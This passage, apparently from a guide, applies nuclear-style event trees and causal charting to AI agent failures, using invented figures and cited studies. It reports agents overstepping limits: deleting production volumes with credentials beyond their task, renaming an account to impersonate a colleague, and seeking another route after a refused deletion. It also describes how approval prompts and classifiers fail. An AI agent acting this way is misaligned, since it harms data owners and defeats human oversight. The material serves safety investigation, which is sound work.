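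The first mistake may also come early. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analysed 170 unsafe runs by 12 models in automatically generated test scenarios. In 93 of them, the earliest unsafe behaviour came within the model's first two turns. Unsafe behaviour may come sooner in scenarios written to test safety than in ordinary work, but an analyst still shouldn't assume that it starts late in a run.

The NRC's 1983 guide groups initiating events that require the same response, so one tree can cover each group. An expired password and a mistyped one could share a tree, but a full disk would need another because different safeguards apply.

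The guide also requires a "freeze point", after which analysts ignore design changes until they have finished the first version of the analysis. For an agent, the freeze point should fix the model version, system prompt, tools and permissions, because a change to any of these can alter the probabilities.

### Defining the headings

Each safeguard or decision becomes a heading across the top of the tree. Circumstances can also be headings, such as whether a gas leak ignites or whether the agent can access a production credential.

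The headings normally run from left to right in time order. Where the timing is unclear, the analyst can order them by dependence. *Combining and Portraying Risks*, from the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many large US dams, puts each conditional probability to the right of the events it depends on. In an agent task, a destructive call to a production system needs a credential, so finding the credential comes first.

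Success then needs a precise definition, which may differ between similar systems. After a large pipe break, a reactor needs water from its emergency tanks. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Technology and Regulatory Perspectives* (2016), a training course for inspectors, the reactors at Palo Verde need two of the three tanks on unbroken pipes, while Fort Calhoun needs all three.

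For an agent, the definitions should let an investigator tell from the records which branch a run took. "Agent behaves sensibly" fails this test. These would pass:

| Heading (success) | What counts as failure | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays within its assigned resources | Agent sends any call outside the staging project | Tool calls, compared with a list of staging resources |
| Agent finds no production credential | A token that can change production data enters the agent's history | Exact context, and the token's permissions |
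| Agent sends no destructive call | Agent asks a service to delete or overwrite production data, whether or not the service obeys | Tool calls |
| Something stops the call | The service carries out the request | The service's own log |
| A usable backup exists | Staff cannot restore the data as it stood 24 hours before the deletion | Record of the restoration |

The second definition depends on what a token can do, not on its intended purpose. PocketOS had created its token to manage web addresses, so an investigator using a definition based on purpose would have put that run on the wrong branch.

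### Removing impossible paths

As in the reactor study, five yes-or-no headings give 32 possible paths (2ⁿ for n headings), and most are meaningless. For example, if the agent never sends a destructive call, it doesn't matter whether anything would have stopped one.

The NRC guide illustrates this with a simple imaginary reactor. Its event tree has four headings, which allow 16 paths, but pruning leaves only six. One pump supplies enough emergency coolant, so if the first pump works, the second needs no branch. The tree also stops branching if the reactor fails to shut down, because damage is then assumed.

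The agent's tree also shrinks to six paths. Analysts should remove only the paths that a definition or a fixed rule excludes, because an unlikely path may be the one that matters. For example, an agent whose staging token has too many permissions could delete production data without first finding a production credential, even though that path may seem impossible. The tree below assumes that somebody has checked that the agent's token does not allow this.

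Each remaining path needs an end state. The guide warns against sorting everything into "core melt" and "no core melt", and "data lost" and "data safe" would likewise be too crude here. If the agent reads a production token without using it, the run causes no immediate damage, but somebody should replace the token. A blocked deletion is a near miss that the company would want to count.

### A tree with invented numbers

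The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the conditional probability of each branch along the path:

F = f × P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × P(B₃ | B₁ and B₂) × …

Here f is the number of initiating events per year, B₁ is the first branch taken, and the vertical bar means "given". A frequency can be any positive number, while each probability lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent working on staging tasks meets a credential error 1,000 times a year. In 5% of these runs, it goes outside its assigned resources. It finds a production credential in 30% of those runs, and sends a destructive call in 10% of the runs where it finds one. Half of these calls succeed, and 20% of the completed deletions leave no usable backup.

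```
Errors      Stays in    Finds no    Sends no    Call        Backup   Runs    End state
a year      bounds?     token?      deletion?   blocked?    usable?  a year

          ┌─ 0.95 ────────────────────────────────────────────────── 950     no harm
1,000 ────┤
          │           ┌─ 0.7 ─────────────────────────────────────── 35      entered other systems
          └─ 0.05 ────┤
                      │           ┌─ 0.9 ─────────────────────────── 13.5    production token exposed
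                      └─ 0.3 ─────┤
                                  │           ┌─ 0.5 ─────────────── 0.75    deletion blocked
                                  └─ 0.1 ─────┤

│           ┌─ 0.8 ─── 0.6     temporary outage

└─ 0.5 ─────┤

└─ 0.2 ─── 0.15    permanent loss
```

The bottom path gives 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 unrecoverable losses a year, or about one every seven years. If losses occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%.

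The six frequencies add up to 1,000, which is a useful check on the arithmetic. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Tree Analysis* (2019) explains that the frequencies of paths can be added if the paths can't both happen in the same run. So production data disappears, at least temporarily, in 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 runs a year.

Because the formula is a product, halving any one of the five failure probabilities halves the permanent losses, so the company can choose whichever is cheapest and most certain to change. Removing delete permissions from every token the agent can reach would bring the second probability close to zero. Telling the agent to be careful might reduce the first and third, but the company would have to test it to know by how much.

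### When the backups are on the deleted volume

Now suppose that the 0.2 came from the company's monthly restoration tests, one in five of which failed. Somebody then discovers that the hosting service keeps each volume's backups on the volume itself, as Railway did. A call that deletes the volume also deletes its backups. On this path, the chance of having no usable backup is 1, and the result is:

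1,000 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 unrecoverable losses a year

That is one every 16 months, five times as often as before, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The restoration tests accurately measured how often a backup fails while the volume still exists, but the tree should use the chance that a backup fails after an agent has deleted the volume.

This is why every probability must be conditional on the path so far. According to *Event Tree Analysis (ETA)*, multiplying the ordinary failure rates of safeguards is valid only if the safeguards are independent, and the conditional figures are not always easy to find. A copy stored elsewhere would bring the figure back below 1.

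A similar mistake is to divide by the wrong number of runs. In this tree, the agent finds a production credential in 15 of 1,000 runs, so an analyst who divides by all the runs in the log gets 0.015. The correct probability for the branch is 0.3, because only 50 runs reach that point. Using 0.015 would make permanent losses look 20 times rarer than they are.

### Retries, open choices and changing order

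Reactor safety systems either start or don't, mostly in a known order, but an agent can try the same action several times, take one that nobody listed, or change the order of its actions from run to run.

#### Retries

Event trees have no symbol for returning to an earlier point. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) reconstructed the workflow of an access-control system from its logs. A coordinating agent called one of two checking agents, and control then returned to the coordinator for the final decision. An event tree of this workflow would have to show the coordinator twice.

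If an agent can retry without limit, drawing every attempt is impossible. The simplest solution is a heading that covers the whole run, such as "agent sends no destructive call before the run ends". Its probability must then cover the whole run too. If the 0.1 in the example were the chance per attempt, and the agent made four independent attempts, the chance of at least one destructive call would be 34%, and permanent losses would rise from 0.15 to about 0.52 a year. Real attempts are rarely independent, because the agent reads the result of each one before making the next.

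Another option is a model that allows the system to recover and fail again. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) use a Markov model, in which a system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. They measure a safeguard by how much it lowers the chance of reaching the catastrophic state within a given time. In their warehouse-robot example, the safeguards cut the chance of reaching that state within three-quarters of a second from about 77% to 51%.

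Karim and colleagues say their risk scores use default values and are suitable only for comparison. In a standard Markov model, the next move depends only on the present state. An agent labelled "recovered" may still have a production token in its history, so the states would need to record whether it does.

#### Open choices

A heading can have more than two branches. After finding a production token, an agent might ignore it, report it, use it to read data, use it to delete data, or do something else. The branch probabilities must add up to 1. A large share for "something else" means the analyst's list is missing something important.

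To count these choices, an analyst has to decide which actions to treat as the same. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to do this for agents that reply in free text. The model reads all the sessions, writes a shared list of activities such as "request confirmation", and labels every turn from that list. The same method could label commands, but a label such as "clean up storage" might cover both deleting temporary files and deleting a database, so a person should check a sample of the actions under each label.

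A tree built only from a list of safeguards can also miss harmful actions. Acosta and Siu (1993), in *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*, point out that reactor studies rarely identified cases of operators turning off a safety system they needed, although this was a major cause of the Three Mile Island accident. Besides asking whether each safeguard works, an analyst should ask what damage the agent could do with each of its tools.

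#### Changing order

The accounts of the PocketOS deletion leave it unclear whether the agent decided to delete a volume before or after it found the token. If the headings record only that both happened before the call, one path covers either order, as long as the order doesn't affect the later probabilities. But an agent that has already decided to delete something may be much more likely to use a token it finds, and then the two orders need separate branches.

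### Choosing between broader headings and a dynamic tree

Broader headings take less work and keep the tree small enough to read, but each probability becomes an average over runs that may be very different. An average of 10% could mean that every run has a 10% chance of a destructive call, or that runs with several failed logins have a 40% chance and the others almost none. In the second case, an obvious repair would be to stop the agent after a few failed logins.

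A dynamic event tree preserves such differences by letting the sequence branch at many points in time. A computer generates the paths from rules for when to branch, what affects the probabilities and when to stop, so the analyst doesn't draw the tree in advance.

Acosta and Siu applied this method to a burst tube in a reactor's steam generator. Every 30 seconds of simulated time, their program calculated pressures and temperatures, then branched according to which equipment worked, what the operators believed was wrong and what they planned to do. Each path kept its own history, so a crew that had misdiagnosed the problem was likely to stick to its diagnosis.

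The difficulty is the number of paths. Two systems that can each work or fail have four combinations at every time step, which makes 16 paths after two steps and more than a million after ten. The program therefore dropped very rare paths, and merged paths only when they had the same equipment and crew states and nearly equal pressures and temperatures.

An agent's steps are natural places to branch. The program could track which tokens are in the history, how many calls have failed and whether the harness has compacted the early history. But no formula predicts a language model's next action the way physics predicts the behavior of water and steam, so the analyst would have to guess the probabilities or run the model in a test environment. Merging branches is also riskier, because two histories that look alike to the analyst may affect the model differently.

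Broader headings are the better start for most investigations. A dynamic tree is worth the effort when retries or timing seem to matter and the company can safely run its agent thousands of times.

### Finding branch points in many logs

Analysts can find where agents' paths divide with process mining software, which combines many logs into one diagram of the routes the runs took. Fournier and colleagues used it on their 290 runs of the calculator application and found several splits. At one split, the Calculator agent did the division, and then either it or the manager agent did the addition.

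The paper distinguishes decision points, which the developer specified, from variation points, which arise because the model behaves inconsistently. To classify this split, a language model searched the application's instructions for its source. It found a rule that addition comes after division, but nothing about which agent should do the addition. The developer therefore intended the order, but probably not the choice of agent.

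Removing an unintended branch like this may be easier than estimating its probability. The researchers first gave the manager an empty list of tools, but it still used some. After they also tightened the written instructions, only the Calculator used the tools. Any probability estimated from the original 290 runs would then have been out of date.

Process mining can also help when the order of steps varies, within limits. *TraceCompiler* (2026) explains that classical methods treat two steps as independent only when the logs contain both orders. If an agent always reads the policy before the customer's record, the logs can't show whether the order matters. *TraceCompiler* instead identifies which steps used the results of earlier ones.

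The main weakness of process mining for safety work is that it finds only the branches that some run has taken. If no agent has yet deleted a production volume, the mined diagram will lack that branch, and an analyst must add it by hand.

### Where the figures come from

The company's logs are the best source of probabilities for common events, such as credential errors. If a safeguard follows fixed rules, its code may show that the probability of it working is either 0 or 1.

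A fault tree can help when several things must go wrong before a safeguard fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes it as working back from an undesired event through AND and OR conditions. For example, the undesired event "nothing stops the call" might require that the token permits deletion AND that the service has no confirmation step. A person's response to an approval prompt is harder to predict and needs its own evidence.

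Event rates taken from other systems can be badly wrong for a particular system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission course compares estimates for the North Anna plant with industry-wide figures. Loss of outside electrical power was estimated at about once in nine years for the plant, compared with once in 35 years for the industry. For a large coolant leak, the plant's estimate was 200 times the industry's. An agent's failure rate on a public benchmark may be just as poor a guide to its behaviour on a company's own servers.

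Published incidents are even harder to use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) noted that there was little data on real failures of agent systems, partly because companies worry about their reputations. More accounts have appeared since, including those of PocketOS and Hugging Face. But an account of one deletion doesn't show how many agents met a similar error and behaved well, so we can't calculate a rate from it.

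When analysts have no counts, they use judgement. Acosta and Siu rated the likelihood of each of the crew's possible choices in words, then converted the words to numbers, using 0.10 for "very unlikely", 0.30 for "unlikely" and 0.70 for "likely". This keeps the estimates consistent with each other, though not necessarily correct. For agents, analysts can often replace such guesses with results from test runs.

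### How uncertain the figures are

Suppose we observe destructive calls in 10% of the runs that reach a branch point. The true rate could be quite different if there were only a few runs. These are 95% ranges, calculated by the exact binomial method:

| Runs that reached the branch point | Destructive calls | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% to 17% |
| 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
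| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% |

Because the probability for this branch comes from 2 calls in 20 runs, the estimate of permanent losses could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.48 a year, even if the other figures are exactly right. An analyst can combine the uncertainty in all the branches by drawing a random value for each from its range, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times.

Fournier and colleagues use a simpler formula for the number of runs needed, n = Z²p(1 − p)/E², where p is the observed share of runs taking a branch, E is the acceptable margin of error, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Of their 290 runs, 122 reached the split after division, so the margin of error was about 5.7 percentage points. The formula is unreliable for rare events and small samples. For 2 calls in 20 runs, it gives a range of −3% to 23%.

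A branch can also be too rare to appear in the logs. To be 95% confident of seeing a branch at least once when 1% of runs take it, an analyst needs about 300 runs that reach the branch point. In the staging example, only 15 runs a year reach the point where the agent could use a production credential, so collecting 300 from ordinary logs would take 20 years.

Comparing the totals for two designs can be safer than relying on either one. If moving the company's backups off the volume cuts the chance of having no usable backup from 1 to 0.2, permanent losses fall by 80%, whatever the four earlier probabilities are.

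## How early errors carry forward through a run

An event tree multiplies the probabilities along a path, and the simplest model of a long run does the same with its steps. If a run needs all n of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, then:

P(run succeeds) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete about 37% of its 100-step runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). Half of all runs would have failed by step 69.

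Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) invert the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find the longest run that an agent completes with probability s. That length is about ln s / ln p steps, where p is the success rate at each step. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore extends the run that an agent has a 50% chance of completing from about 69 steps to 693. They offer this only as an illustration, because it assumes that p is constant and that the agent never corrects an error, and real agents break both assumptions.

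### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data on software tasks. Task length is the time a person needs to complete the task. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given success so far. If the hazard is constant, each agent has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

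The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

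*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) revises the earlier view, used in the half-life model, that an agent's hazard rate is constant throughout a task. It draws on Gus Hamilton's fit of a Weibull curve to the data. The curve has an extra parameter, k, and the hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every agent had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. If that is right, the half-life model is too pessimistic about tasks longer than an agent's 50% mark and too optimistic about shorter ones.

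The hazard can appear to fall with task length even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes. The overall success rate drops by 28% as task length goes from 0 to 10 minutes, but by only 7% from 100 to 110 minutes, because by then nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

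Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual success curves can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show how much of the curve comes from differences between tasks. For all five of the most capable models in METR's older data release, including o3 and GPT-5, the repeated runs are evidence against a constant or falling hazard. The newer release is less clear, because the result disappears for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on.

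Zhao's result also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that repeated runs are independent. Even if the result holds, it could mean that errors accumulate during a task, or only that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them.

A constant hazard is therefore a reasonable rough guide for tasks that agents complete about 50% of the time, but nobody has established that it describes recent models. It is a bad basis for predicting very reliable performance. Ord points out that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time.

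### When errors can be repaired

The formula pⁿ treats every error as fatal, but an agent that opens the wrong file can usually close it and open the right one. A better model gives the run two states, sound and in error. At each step, a sound run goes wrong with probability e, and a run in error recovers with probability r. The chance that the run is sound after n steps is:

P(sound after n steps) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

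With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the average error lasts five steps. The last part of the formula soon approaches zero, and the chance settles at 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, for the rest of the run.

An agent cannot repair the damage from an irreversible action. If it deletes a volume containing the only backup, it may notice the mistake at the next step and correct its plan, but the data is still gone. The model needs a third state for this, which a run cannot leave once it enters. If a run in error has a 2% chance of taking an irreversible action at each step, and the other figures stay the same, one error in eleven ends in permanent damage.

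| After step | Sound, if errors are fatal | Sound, if errors are repaired | Sound, if errors are repaired but 2% of steps in error do permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 88% |
| 500 | 1% | 95% | 62% |

In the last column, the risk of permanent damage again compounds with each step, but more slowly. About half of the runs will have caused it by step 800.

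Measured repair rates suggest that one value of r can't cover every error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using desktop software and websites. Agents recovered without help from 55% of the errors in desktop tasks and 33% of those in web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, but the slowest took 78. If every error had a 20% chance of repair at each step, 99% would be repaired within 21 steps. Agents seem to repair some errors almost at once and others rarely or never, so an error that has lasted ten steps may well be permanent.

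The recovery rate also depends on the model. On the desktop tasks, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of their errors, and those running the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66%. Recovering from only some errors may not help much. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18% of those in which they recovered from some and 21% of those in which they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably have errors that are easier to recover from, so these figures don't show how many failures recovery would have prevented.

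An agent can also fail to repair an error after evidence of it appears in the record. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs in full. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. Because the researchers chose only failed runs, these figures can't show how often agents repair errors, but they do suggest looking for ignored warnings soon after the first error.

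### When models read their own mistakes

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task simple enough to rule out poor planning or missing knowledge as causes of failure. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

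Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell as the task went on. The two likely explanations were the growing length of the text and the effect of the models' own earlier mistakes.

To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a wrong starting total could not by itself lower accuracy.

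When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The largest models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for these large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

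The Qwen3 models did not show this effect with "thinking" switched on, so that they wrote out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training by trial and error had oriented these models toward the correct answer. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers when reasoning about a new one.

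This test does not show that current agents, most of which reason in this way, are safe from their own errors, because Qwen3 was the only family of thinking models in it. More importantly, an agent often has to use its earlier conclusions. The refund agent could pay the wrong amount simply by copying the "$640" it had written in its case note, without becoming careless in general.

The effect is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% involved something similar, such as an agent repeating the same useless search, but they acknowledge that judging which steps were correct is subjective in such tasks.

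Removing old turns from the history reduced self-conditioning in the number task, where the model needed only the latest total, but an agent may need much more of its history. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a call that has just failed, notes that clearing the history before a retry also removes the information about what went wrong.

### When the repository is already damaged

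An error can also survive outside the history. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), a test for coding agents, measures the effect of errors left in a shared code repository. It uses 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Most chains contain three bugs, in the order the project's developers fixed them, and the fixes overlap in the code they change.

Seven models attempted the bugs under three conditions. In the first, the repository contained the developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs. In the second, it contained the agent's attempted fixes instead, and the agent started each new bug with an empty history. The third was the same as the second, except that the agent kept its history from one bug to the next.

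The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the correct repository and 36.5% in the one they had changed themselves. Keeping the history raised the latter figure only slightly, to 36.9% on average, although GPT-5.5 gained about five percentage points.

The later bugs were not harder in themselves. These are the results for GPT-5.5 on the three-bug chains:

| Repository | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
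|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes | 61% | 70% | 76% |
| Agent's own earlier fixes | 63% | 41% | 28% |

When the researchers could trace a later failure to one shared file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one chain, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. The agent later made the correct change for another bug, but the test failed because it depended on the three files the agent had not edited.

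"Damaged" is a slightly harsh word for some of these repositories, because an agent may have fixed everything the bug report asked for and still left out code that a later test needs. Jin and colleagues concede that some tests check for things nobody could have inferred from the reports. They also attribute 48% of the later failures to the inherited repository because the agent had fixed the same bugs in the correct repository. Each bug apparently had only one attempt per condition, so luck may explain some of these differences, but the fall from 76% to 28% is too large and too consistent across models to be luck.

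### Charting the two kinds of error

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates the history an agent sees from the state of its environment. The number task changed only the history, and ChainSWE mainly changed the environment. In a real failure, one mistake often changes both.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

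| Event | Condition it left | Where the condition was |
|---|---|---|
| Chat server renamed the administrator's account | Account had Alex Turner's name | World |
| Chat server delivered the question to another colleague | Alex Turner had not received the question | World |
| Agent reported that it was waiting for a reply | Earlier reports of waiting were in the agent's history | History |

On an events-and-causal-factors chart, the investigator should label each condition's oval "history" or "world". A history condition begins when its text enters the agent's history and ends if compaction removes that text. Its arrows should go only to later decisions by agents that read the text. An arrow can be solid if a later step plainly reuses the text's content, such as the $640 in the refund case. If the investigator only suspects that earlier mistakes made the agent more careless, the arrow should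 start from a presumptive condition.

A world condition can affect any agent or person who uses the system, and it lasts until somebody changes it back. In the simulated company, nobody restored the account's name. The chart may therefore have to continue after the run ends.

If it isn't obvious where an error was located, the investigator can ask whether a new agent with an empty history would have encountered it. A new agent would have encountered the renamed account, but not the 81 reports of waiting.

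The right repair depends on whether the error persists in the agent's history, in the outside world, or in both. Starting a new session clears the history but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Restoring an agent's saved state has the same limitation, and Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. It can also add to the damage, because a restored agent may have no record of a payment it made and may make it again. Restoring only the files leaves the agent with its wrong conclusion, which it may act on again.

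### Multiplying probabilities when errors carry forward

The probability at each branch point of an event tree must be conditional on the path so far. Using an agent's average success rate there is a mistake, because that average mixes runs that carry an error with runs that don't.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can greatly underestimate how often a whole run succeeds. In ChainSWE, GPT-5.5 worked in repositories it had changed itself and fixed 62.5% of first bugs, 40.5% of second bugs and 28.2% of third bugs. Multiplying these rates predicts that it would fix 7% of whole chains, but it fixed about 23%. Successes clustered because an agent that had fixed the first two bugs had a sound repository in which to fix the third. Failures clustered too, so multiplying the failure rates also underestimates how often every fix in a chain fails.

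A tree for a long task should therefore have a heading such as "agent corrects the error before its first irreversible action", with separate probabilities on the branches after it. In the simple repair model, the chance of a correction within m steps is 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ, where r is the chance of a correction at each step. With r = 0.2, that is 49% if the irreversible action comes three steps after the error, and 89% if it comes ten steps after. These figures are probably too high for longer gaps, given how many errors the agents in Duan and colleagues' study never repaired. Counting corrections in runs that contained the same kind of error gives a better estimate.

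One error can also defeat several safeguards. If the refund agent checks the payment against its own case note, and a second agent checks it against a summary of that note, both will probably approve $640. A payment service that compares the refund with the warehouse's count doesn't use the note, so an error in the agent's history doesn't make that check less likely to work. An error in the warehouse's record would get past all three checks.

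## Human approval prompts as branch points

A person who approves an agent's actions is another safeguard that an earlier error can defeat. In the lunch example, the manager clicked "allow" on an email whose address the prompt didn't display. An event tree usually gives approval one heading with two branches, "refused" and "allowed". This hides the several ways approval can fail, each of which needs a different repair.

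### When a prompt appears

In a coding agent, an approval prompt typically displays a command or a file change. The user can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about similar ones. Settings determine when a prompt appears. These are the main ones in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

| Setting | Effect on prompts |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | A prompt before every file write and shell command, unless an allow rule covers it |
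| Allow rule | No prompt for commands that match a pattern, such as any command that starts Python |
| "Don't ask again" | One answer becomes a standing permission |
| Bypass mode | No prompts |
| Auto mode | A classifier allows or blocks actions in the user's place |

Manual approval was the default when Anthropic introduced auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Manual approval is cautious, but it prevents users from starting a long task and walking away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. So in many recent runs, no person was asked to approve a harmful command.

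The classifier in auto mode is a second language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read files and edit files inside the project without a check by the classifier, but shell commands and web requests normally need its approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

An investigator needs to know the mode at the step in question, because a user can switch modes during a session. The settings file alone can be misleading, because auto mode ignores any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code but leaves that rule in the file.

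### Five questions about one approval

For a prompt to stop a harmful action, five things normally have to go right.

| Question | Records that help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the harness raise a prompt? | Mode and allow rules at that step; harness's log of prompts |
| Did the prompt show what the action would do? | Exact text on the screen; any script that the command would run |
| Did the person read it? | Time between display and answer; number of earlier prompts; interview |
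| What did the person answer? | Answer, account name, and whether the answer also covered later actions |
| Did the system act on that answer? | Tool's own log, compared with the request on the screen |

Approval prompts often show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains. The investigator therefore needs both the prompt and the script as it was at the time of approval.

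The hardest question to answer is whether the person read the prompt. If they approved a forty-line command after half a second, they almost certainly didn't read it. A two-minute gap is much weaker evidence that they did, because they may have been doing something else.

A refusal can also be ambiguous, because the user may be rejecting one action or a whole approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems distinguish between the two. If a user refuses one deletion command, the agent may still look for another way to free the same disk space, so the investigator should follow the run past the refusal before recording that the safeguard worked.

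The five questions can replace a single heading on an event tree, such as "something stops the call" in the tree for staging tasks. Suppose, using invented figures, that the harness raises a prompt for 60% of harmful calls, 70% of those prompts show the effect, people read half of them, they refuse 90% of the harmful requests they have read and understood, and the system obeys 99% of refusals. If people allow everything they haven't understood, the chance of stopping a harmful call is:

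0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.19

If people read every prompt, this would rise only to 37%, because many harmful calls would still have no prompt or an uninformative one.

### Charting standing permissions and missing prompts

Like any other permission, a standing permission goes on the chart as a condition. The event that created it needs a note of what the person was looking at. Here is an invented example:

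| Line | Date | Event | Conditions that bore on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary | 3 March | Developer clicked "don't ask again" | Prompt showed a Python command that ran some tests |
| Primary | 9 June | Harness ran a Python script | Standing permission covered every Python command |
| Primary | 9 June | Script deleted 312 files (loss event) | Agent had written the script one step earlier |

In March, the developer approved a test and gave up the chance to see later Python commands, so it would be misleading to write that the developer approved the deletion.

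A missing prompt is charted like any other action not taken, so the rectangle might contain "harness ran the command" and the oval "bypass mode was on". At PocketOS, no prompt came between the agent's call and the deletion, so the chart should not include a human approval there.

When a classifier allows an action, the chart should show that decision in a separate rectangle, as it would for any other actor. The investigator should save the classifier's version and the text it received. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so it may have judged an action without information that the agent had.

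### How often people approve

The earlier of Anthropic's two engineering accounts reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the August announcement reports 97%. Neither explains how Anthropic counted, so the difference may not mean that users became less careful.

Many users also avoid prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Most of these rules were broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run any code. Also, 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

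*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work instead of checking each action in advance, so an investigator should look for interruptions as well as answers to prompts.

Reviewing the finished code doesn't replace either kind of supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code. For example, if an agent deletes a database, a colleague reviewing the next set of code changes won't see the deletion.

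### Approval of harmful requests

An overall approval rate reveals almost nothing about how often people approve harmful requests, because harmful requests are rare. Let q be the share of prompts that are harmful, b the approval rate for harmless prompts and h the approval rate for harmful ones. Then:

overall approval rate = (1 − q)b + qh

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and people approve 93% of all requests. The share of harmful requests they approve (h) could be anything from 0 to 1, because the approval rate for harmless requests would only differ slightly, from 93.09% at h = 0 to 92.99% at h = 1.

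A reviewer who allowed every harmless request and refused every harmful one would approve 99.9% of these prompts, so a high approval rate is not in itself evidence of carelessness. Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex. One reason it gives is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. That may be true, but the difference could also arise because plans need changes far more often than commands do.

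To measure h, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic hired a vendor to test 1,053 paid professionals on coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, even if the participant approved it. Participants knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured.

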